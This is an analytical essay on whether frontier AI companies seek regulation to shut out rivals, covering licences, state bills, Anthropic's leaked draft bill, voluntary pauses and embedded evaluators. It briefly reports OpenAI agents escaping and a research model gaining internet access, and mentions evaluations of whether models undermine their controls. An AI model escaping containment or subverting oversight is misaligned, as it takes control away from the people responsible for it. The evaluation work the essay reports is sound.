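A size threshold reverses the effect. In the last row of the table, the large developer pays $20 million that its small rival does not, and the rival stays in business. But a company just below the threshold faces a different problem. If its revenue grows from $490 million to $510 million, the new compliance cost takes up the whole increase. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* cites studies in which unusually many firms stayed just below such thresholds. The threshold is probably a minor concern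 for an AI start-up whose revenue doubles every year.

Exemptions for small companies are also weak evidence of generosity, because a large AI company that wants a law passed may have to accept them. Stigler observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the government's 1959 oil import quotas, the smallest refineries received 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%.

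### The accusers

Several well-known people in the technology industry made this charge in 2023. In June Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in start-ups, used Yandle's terms in an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*. He cast the executives who called for regulation as bootleggers who wanted the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source models, which anyone can download and run. In October Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture the regulation of their industry.

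Ng has since distinguished between people who sincerely fear extinction, whom he respects, and companies that use that fear. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter to his readers, he compares those companies to oil producers, which he says spent years making people afraid of nuclear power. If he is right, the oil industry, which played down the dangers of oil, also exaggerated the dangers of nuclear power, a competitor.

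In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the California law it had supported exempted them. In September 2026 Sacks challenged the companies to slow down without waiting to be forced.

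Jensen Huang is said to have made a more personal version of this charge, that Dario Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely and therefore wants to control the whole industry. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025), Amodei calls this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". Nvidia answered that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" would make AI less safe and less democratic.

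Most of these accusers had money at stake too. Meta was giving its models away, Andreessen's firm owned shares in companies that regulation might slow down, and Nvidia sells chips whose export Anthropic wants to limit.

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, has less obvious reasons to complain. His *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) answered Amodei's September essay within a week. He believes Amodei means what he writes, and doesn't believe the same of Altman or Musk. But he argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was then ahead in the race, and that Amodei would revise them if they got in the company's way. Amodei wants the government to require testing and audits that Anthropic has already introduced.

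Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year and Anthropic already spends $18 million of that voluntarily. A law would cost Anthropic another $2 million, while a rival of the same size that has done nothing would have to spend the full $20 million. Exempting start-ups would not remove this advantage, because Anthropic would have it over companies of its own size. But any law based on good practice favors the companies that already follow it, and it would be odd if only companies with poor practices could ask for such a law.

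### Altman's licences and the European law

No AI company has come closer to asking for protection from competitors than OpenAI did in May 2023. In written testimony to the Senate, quoted in Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI ‘Licenses’*, Altman recommended "licensing or registration requirements for development and release" of models above a crucial threshold of capabilities. He wanted a new federal agency to license and audit models, according to Fortune (2025). A licence is the control over entry that Stigler described, because a newcomer needs the government's approval to start.

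The Nation complained that under this system only companies rich enough to pay for safety work could develop AI. Altman had anticipated part of this objection. GeekWire reported that he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own. Mammoth Times reported that he later said "regulatory capture is bad" and that the rules should leave alone start-ups and open-source models below the threshold.

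But Altman's threshold was based on what a model can do, not the size of the company that made it. A small team that found a cheap way to train a powerful model would have needed a licence, just as OpenAI would. If the danger comes from the model, that is the right threshold, but a company worried about clever newcomers would also choose it.

OpenAI took a different position in Europe, where legislators were already working on a law. The European Union was deciding whether its AI Act should treat general-purpose systems as high-risk, a category with heavy legal duties. *Time* obtained documents in June 2023 showing that OpenAI had lobbied against this the year before. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The text that the European Parliament approved did not treat all general-purpose systems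 as high-risk. In the month he testified to the Senate, Altman also said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the law, but he withdrew the threat within days.

If OpenAI had wanted costly rules to keep out its rivals, it should have welcomed the European ones. It seems instead to prefer rules that do not exist yet. By 2025 Altman had turned against requiring government approval in the United States too. One explanation is that licences would no longer have protected OpenAI from its main competitors, since Google, Meta and Anthropic could all have afforded them. Another is that he had never much wanted to keep out competitors, and had become less worried about the danger or more worried about the cost of regulation.

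### Two Californian bills

California's SB 1047 would have required safety plans and testing for models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill, OpenAI asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead, and Meta called it a positive step after he signed it.

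The main duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic has to comply but most start-ups don't, so Sacks's complaint about start-ups fits the law poorly. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic also helped to pass similar laws in New York and Illinois. These laws require little extra work from Anthropic because it was already publishing much of what they require, so its support for them is weak evidence of sacrifice. That support isn't good evidence of a plan to shut out small companies either.

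### Amodei's plan for mandatory testing

In June 2026 Amodei went beyond disclosure and asked for rules more like those for aircraft. Outside testers would have to examine each powerful model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research, which could make the others worse. If a model failed, the government could block its release or reverse it. He said he had not asked for this earlier because nobody knew in 2023 or 2024 exactly what to test for, and a poorly targeted law might have produced paperwork and missed the danger.

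The plan summarized in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply only to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁵ calculations and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that only five to ten American firms were making frontier systems.

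Such a law would exempt an ordinary start-up but cover a new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors, even one with no sales, because of its research spending. That seems reasonable if the aim is to catch dangerous models, but it also means that the only kind of newcomer able to challenge Anthropic would have to comply from early on.

The size conditions don't address Ng and Huang's complaint, which is about open source. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that thousands of people have downloaded. Testing before release would therefore burden large developers that give their models away the most, and small businesses that use those models for free might have to buy access to Claude or ChatGPT. Safety is a reason to be stricter with models that nobody can recall, but Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want this. That combination of reasons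 is very close to the one in Yandle's example of Sunday closing laws.

### The draft bill that leaked

Anthropic's representatives had been showing members of Congress a draft bill, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). *Politico* published the text in October 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

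Advocates of AI safety were the angriest about the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bill two House members had introduced in July, and found the draft much weaker. Under the draft, testers could certify themselves, so they would probably compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the testers. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm its developer, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale.

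The draft would also have overridden the state laws on frontier AI that Anthropic had supported, and it gave the department no power to set stricter standards later. In June Anthropic had written that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. But Hashim found that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on company security and models that escape containment.

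Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that congressional offices had wanted to see what the June framework would look like as a bill. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz replied that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it would accept. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic would rewrite part of the draft.

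This episode damages Anthropic's reputation for wanting strict rules, but also the theory that it wants regulation to keep out competitors. Cheap audits from self-certified testers would not keep anybody out. A company trying to exclude rivals would have asked for demanding tests, licensed testers and a regulator that could refuse approval. The draft is easier to explain as the work of a company afraid of what the government might do to it.

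### The five principles of November

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei asked for much more. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed that any law on frontier AI should rest on five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
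2. Government agencies, or testers that the government licenses, examine every frontier model. The government can block a release, and it can also stop training or internal use.
3. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to build its successors.
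5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle fixes two of the faults critics found in the draft bill, because the government would license the testers and could block a model through an administrative process. Amodei also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Karpf had accused him in September of wanting the industry to regulate itself, and that part of the criticism no longer applies.

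Amodei may have changed his mind or listened to his critics. Democrats had also just won both houses of Congress and were promising to regulate AI, which made a law more likely and gave his company good reason to help write it.

The fifth principle could protect Anthropic's lead or erode it, depending on how the law measures speed. Suppose the leading company's best model scores 100 on some scale and a rival's scores 80. If the law lets each company improve by 10% a year, they reach 110 and 88 after a year, and the gap grows from 20 points to 22. If the law instead sets one ceiling of 110 for the whole industry, the leader has to wait when it reaches 110, while the rival may catch up as fast as it can.

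Amodei's proposals on China would shut out competitors most directly. He wants to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop Chinese companies from using data centres remotely, and crack down on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Small Chinese companies would not be exempt. His stated reason is that democracies can slow down only if they keep their lead. But Chinese developers also compete with Anthropic for customers, and distillation is a cheap way to copy its product.

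### The White House Accord

While Congress argued, the largest companies made promises to President Donald Trump in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with him on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Amodei writes that the accord called for industry-wide steps like his embedded evaluators.

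Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Nvidia's participation is notable, given what Huang has said about regulation.

Since the accord is voluntary, it can't stop a newcomer from training a model. It could affect newcomers later if Congress or a court treats the six companies' standards as the normal way to run an AI laboratory.

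| Proposal | Who would have to comply | Could it keep out a newcomer? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's licences, May 2023 | Developers of models above a capability threshold | Yes, if the newcomer had built a powerful model |
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Only a very well-funded one |
| SB 53, signed in 2025 | Mainly frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Hardly |
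| Amodei's testing plan, June 2026 | Developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, for their largest models | Only a very well-funded one |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | The companies that agreed to it | No |
| Amodei's five principles, November 2026 | Frontier AI companies | Possibly, depending on how the law limits speed |

### Research on capture

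AI regulators depend unusually heavily on the companies they regulate. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources, and the industry knows much more than the government. Officials who realise how little they know ask experts for advice, and most of those experts work for the companies.

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), asking what regulatory capture would look like in the United States and how companies might bring it about. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems the government discusses. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten influence over academics, and nine control of information. The experts worried mainly that capture would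 leave the country with no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily. The study reports what these experts suspect and doesn't measure how often capture happens.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used existing research and journalism to list 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture in five categories. They then read 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, and found 249 instances of these mechanisms. The most common categories were influence over public debate and knowledge, and evasion of existing laws on matters such as copyright, privacy and competition.

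Birhane and colleagues also recorded the arguments that accompanied these instances. The most frequent were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape, and that the national interest requires less of it. They do not claim to measure how much capture there is, and a count of news stories partly reflects what journalists choose to cover. Still, these are the arguments of companies that want fewer rules, whereas a company trying to use regulation to keep out competitors would tell legislators that the rules were too weak.

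### Influence without a moat

Exempting small developers answers the charge that a rule will crush start-ups, but it does not show that the public got the rule it needed. A law can exempt every start-up and still contain whatever the largest companies it covers wanted, such as a slow procedure for blocking models or a clause that cancels stricter state laws. Anthropic's leaked draft had both. It would not have eliminated any competitors, but it might have left the public with less protection.

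Companies also oppose regulation more often than they seek rules that keep out competitors. ProMarket (2021) notes that industries fight new regulations too often for Stigler's theory to explain how most regulations begin. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which itself opposes a central AI regulator, says that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. Birhane and colleagues mention that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have backed a political fund that promotes industry-friendly policies. This spending would be strange if heavy regulation benefited large AI companies.

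Cigarette makers gained from delay, so they needed the public to stay unsure about the danger. A company that warns of catastrophe to keep out competitors needs a law, and it will get one sooner if people agree that the danger is real. The company may leave customers with fewer choices and higher prices, but it has no reason to encourage doubt about the danger until the law has passed.

The accusation can delay regulation whether or not it is true. A senator who believes Anthropic's warnings are a trick to hurt start-ups has a reason to vote against a testing law without looking at the tests. Nvidia and the investors in unregulated start-ups would benefit from that vote without having to dispute any evidence about what the models do.

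## Have the companies that warn slowed down?

Scott Alexander's 2023 blog post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* opens by asking readers to imagine a statement on climate change from ExxonMobil. In this thought experiment, the company calls preventing climate change its core value and has listened to the leading environmentalists. It promises to do everything they want once climate change starts to be a real threat, but it remains an oil company until then.

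Alexander was describing how OpenAI's plans for advanced AI looked to him. OpenAI and Anthropic have since shown more restraint than his imaginary Exxon, in the sense of giving up speed, revenue or capability for safety. In the second half of 2026, both companies stopped or postponed some training and gave outside evaluators access. But the stoppages lasted days or weeks, and each company released a stronger model in November.

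### A promise to be careful later

An environmentalist might welcome the Exxon statement but wonder about the timing. Warming has no obvious point at which it becomes a threat, and an oil company earns money for every year it delays saying that point has come. Even honest managers might wait for a final proof that never comes. DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed harm had the same weakness.

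Alexander thought such a promise was more believable from an AI company, because each half degree of warming does some damage, whereas GPT-3 had hurt nobody. But he also explained how harmless models can still do harm by "burning timeline", or using up the time left to prepare. In 2022, forecasters on Metaculus expected superintelligence in about 2043, which gave safety researchers some twenty years. OpenAI and others then progressed so quickly that the forecast moved to 2031, which left eight. Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted, but a smaller change would have supported the same argument.

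OpenAI answered that people adapt better to a series of gradually stronger models than to one sudden leap. Alexander replied that a company with this aim would release a model, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could from it, and only then release the next. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023, and it was planning to announce GPT-4 within months.

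### The argument for staying in the race

Few people at the leading developers argue that going fast is safe. Their defence is that stopping alone would not help:

1. Several companies and countries can build powerful AI, so it will arrive whether or not any one of them takes part.
2. A careful company near the front can push its rivals to be more careful.
3. If that company stopped alone, less careful ones would take over the lead.

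In June 2026 Anthropic warned that a slowdown by one company could backfire if less cautious ones carried on (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles*, 2026). That month OpenAI argued that governments, "not private companies acting alone", must decide the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But Coxon described his former colleagues at Anthropic as "locked in a race to get there first" (TheWrap).

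The developers are right that others would carry on. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei estimates the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that China is seldom more than a year behind them. The American government also wants the companies to continue. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause," because China wouldn't.

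But the companies that describe the race as unavoidable also helped to start it. According to Alexander, people who worried about AI in the early 2010s hoped that DeepMind could work slowly without a serious rival. OpenAI's founders ended that hope in 2015, and some OpenAI employees later left to found Anthropic. Each new company made it more likely that somebody else would build the technology anyway.

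### Can a careful leader improve its rivals?

Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top" and describes in his November essay how it works in hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

The best evidence for him is that when he promised on 12 September 2026 to admit outside evaluators, Altman matched the promise the same day. Even CA23, a hostile pseudonymous critic, grants in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

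Amodei admits that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this is a bad tradeoff. Anthropic's rivals have to compete with it on capability as well as on safety, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that even the best company's safety practices are far from adequate. Mowshowitz also points to a footnote in which Amodei concedes that the strategy works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep some of its influence.

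### When does it pay to slow down alone?

Axios calls the developers' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does best by racing, although all would be better off if all slowed down. Whether that description fits depends on how much the companies fear a catastrophe, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two companies each decide whether to slow down or race, and the table gives one company's profit and the chance of a catastrophe.

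| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | Profit 50, risk 2% | Profit 20, risk 8% |
| The company races | Profit 90, risk 8% | Profit 50, risk 10% |

Suppose the company counts a catastrophe as a loss of 500. If its rival slows down, racing earns the company an extra 40 and adds six percentage points of risk, an expected loss of 30, so it races. If its rival races, slowing down would reduce its expected loss by only 10 and its profit by 30, so it still races. The rival reasons the same way. Both end up with the profit they would have made by slowing down together, at five times the risk. This is a true prisoner's dilemma, and the companies need somebody to enforce an agreement.

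If the loss is 1,000, racing against a slow rival still earns the company an extra 40 but adds an expected loss of 60, so it prefers to slow down as long as its rival does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each company needs good evidence that the other has slowed down, but they don't need anyone to punish cheating. If the loss is above 1,500, the company should slow down whatever its rival does.

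An executive who thinks AI could kill everyone ought to count the loss as enormous, so executives who invoke the prisoner's dilemma seem to give their own warnings too little weight. Their one good reply is that slowing down alone could let less careful companies take the lead and raise the risk, whereas the example assumes it would lower the risk from 10% to 8%. If it did raise the risk, no loss would be large enough to justify slowing down. The whole defence depends on this claim, and nobody has measured whether it is true.

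During a long argument in November 2026, Scott Alexander published an essay against making "SURA", short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", the main demand of AI companies. According to *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander still supports a global pause but also wants to keep open a "plan C", in which the good companies build dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can and then use their lead to make it safe.

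Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replied that this is functionally the same as the plan of people who simply want to win. Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls Alexander one of his heroes. Alexander had doubted a similar plan in 2023, writing that it would work only if a company could get and keep a lead, and then used it for safety rather than lucrative products. CA23 forecasts that Anthropic will end up with less than a month of lead to use.

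Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a less drastic option than stopping for good. One company would stop its research on capabilities, move the staff to safety and products, and start again if nobody followed. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, points out that a company can easily define such a pause because it knows its own teams. In the stag hunt above, the rival's best response would be to slow down too. If the rival raced on, the company would have lost some months.

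Nate Soares, who has long warned about superintelligence, isn't sure what a person in this position should do. But in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he argues that a company that builds dangerous AI because it can't stop the race has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that force it to race.

### What became of the earlier promises

OpenAI's charter contains the developers' oldest promise to stop. If a careful, like-minded project came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI still competes with Anthropic. Alexander liked the clause but asked who would decide when the moment had come, or which projects were careful enough.

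OpenAI also wrote in early 2023 that "at some point" the most advanced developers might need to agree to limit how quickly they increased the computing power for new models. In March, the open letter calling for a six-month pause quoted this sentence and replied, "That point is now." The leading developers did not pause. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company in July.

Anthropic made the firmest promise. When it introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it said the policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred more flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

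The phrase comes from the story of Odysseus, who ordered his sailors to tie him up because he knew he would later want to steer towards the Sirens. Such a promise is useful only if it still holds when it becomes hard to keep. An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", although competition was the temptation to expect.

Anthropic does give a reason for the new policy that concerns safety and not just profit. It warns that if one developer paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. But Anthropic could have made the same objection in 2023, when it already had competitors. And two months after dropping the pledge, it kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale although no rule forced it to.

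OpenAI loosened its rules earlier. Its Preparedness Framework of December 2023 barred further work on any model still rated "critical" risk after safeguards were in place. In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its own protections stronger than the rival's.

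OpenAI has since tightened other rules. In November 2026, it reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its frontier training now runs without live internet access. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI wrote these rules after its agents escaped, and the rules restrict how it trains models more than how quickly it trains them.

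### Sacks's challenge and the antitrust problem

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI until March, answered Amodei's September essay within a day. He said that if Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to slow down, they should go ahead, since they were the frontier. The easiest way to avoid building superintelligence, he wrote, was "for you to agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

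He refused the companies' requests to the government. He said they should stop asking it to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to create an approval process, because product liability and the market already disciplined them. Amodei later replied that liability is necessary but not enough. A court can make a company pay for a hacked hospital, but it cannot award damages after an extinction.

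Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. American law lets a company slow down on its own, as Sacks proposed. But competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking the law, which is an obstacle to the joint limits in Amodei's plan. Altman said that safety work need not wait for a waiver.

On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The suit shows that antitrust risk is more than an excuse, since executives now have to consider whether agreeing in public could be used as evidence. Most antitrust experts who answered a question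 from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

### OpenAI stops twice and carries on

OpenAI had paused some of its work before Amodei's essay. In July, according to Axios, Altman called the attack on Hugging Face the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause model training. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

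OpenAI began a broader pause on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. This was real restraint, because the company used its most expensive computers less for 11 days. But OpenAI was responding to a containment failure, as an airline does when it grounds planes to repair a fault, and had not concluded that AI in general was advancing too fast.

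OpenAI's other plans suggest it intends to go faster. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, three days before Pachocki published his essay warning against continuing at full speed. The day the essay came out, the company set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Financial News' *OpenAI at odds* (2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

Anthropic kept releasing models too. It launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei's call to slow down. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first among all public models and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Both companies could reply that they had trained these models mostly before the autumn and that Amodei had never proposed a complete halt, but each still responded to rivals' releases by releasing models of its own.

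### What Anthropic did in November

When Anthropic called for a way to pause AI in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". On 30 November Amodei announced several steps that make this harder to believe, though he called them experiments and not permanent commitments:

- Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.
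- For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security research can still use it.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and is moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders of the teams that build its models.

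The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that the delay also helped Anthropic find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". He is right about its effect on competition. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay uses up half its lead. But six weeks is short compared with the extra year or two that he had written in September could greatly reduce the risk.

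The 14-day wait is smaller still. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first, but Anthropic has adopted less than a quarter of that. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants Anthropic to stop altogether, calculated the resulting delay in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). If people would lose control of AI after six more generations of models, and all progress stopped during each wait, the waits would add 6 × 14 = 84 days. He found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless.

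In practice the wait would slow Anthropic even less, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the new model would make them 20% faster. In 14 days with the old one, they do what would take 14 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose a little over two days. If the new model doubled their speed, they would lose seven. The rule therefore delays research only slightly today, and the delay grows as self-improvement accelerates. That is a sensible design for a speed limit, but a loss of at most 14 days is still small.

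In November METR found that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At that rate, if Anthropic delays for six weeks, it gives up almost twelve weeks of progress at the old pace, but it can also catch up faster.

Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. A single morning's price is little evidence of the long-term cost, but the rise makes the announcement a weak costly signal, since a company that cared only about its share price would have been glad to make it too.

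Anthropic also gives up less by pausing releases than it might seem, because it had started selling the top-ranked model three weeks earlier. It probably gives up more by moving people who build its models to safety work, because companies compete fiercely for such people, and those who now work on monitoring can't help train the next Claude.

Many people who had once seen Anthropic as an ally were not won over by its conduct that autumn. More than 100 protesters, joined by Coxon, had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei maintains that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, but writes that at other times it doesn't,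 or has no choice.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A promise to slow down is more useful if somebody can check it, especially when two companies are in a stag hunt, where each would slow down if it were confident that the other would too. Amodei's plan includes embedded evaluators for this purpose, and he compares them to the supervisors who work inside large banks.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work as independent evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The evaluators see that material and tell the public what they conclude. They should not own shares in the company or depend on it for money.

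Sizov (2026) describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»*, an article in Ukrainian. Six people from METR have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove a few kinds of information, such as customers' data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

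OpenAI's version is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo may explain publicly what it could not examine. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

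Each group works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI had signalled this in September, when it published principles for assessors that included time to fix problems before the public heard of them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), agrees that it falls short of the promise, but he praises the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. So Anthropic's example did lead OpenAI to raise its standards, but only partway.

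Karpf, who had accused Amodei of proposing only what suits Anthropic, doubts that such evaluators can stay independent. Bank supervisors have power because the government sends them and can fine the bank. In his September essay, Karpf gives pay as another reason for doubt. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators doing similar work at the next desk earned $80,000, he expects they would eventually apply to Anthropic. If Anthropic's own funders paid them as much as its staff earn, they would depend on the people they were supposed to check. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before its fraud came to light.

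A further difficulty is that some of METR's evaluators are socially close to people who work for AI developers, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, credits METR for disclosing this but argues that an accountant with such ties would have to refuse the job. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time.

Anthropic's terms meet part of Karpf's objection. Arthur Andersen depended on its clients' fees, whereas Anthropic says its evaluators must not depend on it for money, and METR can complain publicly about anything the company removes. But an evaluator who finds that Anthropic has broken its 14-day rule can only report it. Amodei's proposed law would make evaluators compulsory and let the government stop a training run, which would provide the legal force Karpf thinks evaluators need. OpenAI's record on outside audits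 is worse. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out in September that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals to make them mandatory in states including Massachusetts, according to Axios.

Outsiders can verify the evaluators' work better than they can verify most of the pauses:

| Act | Date | Cost to the company | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
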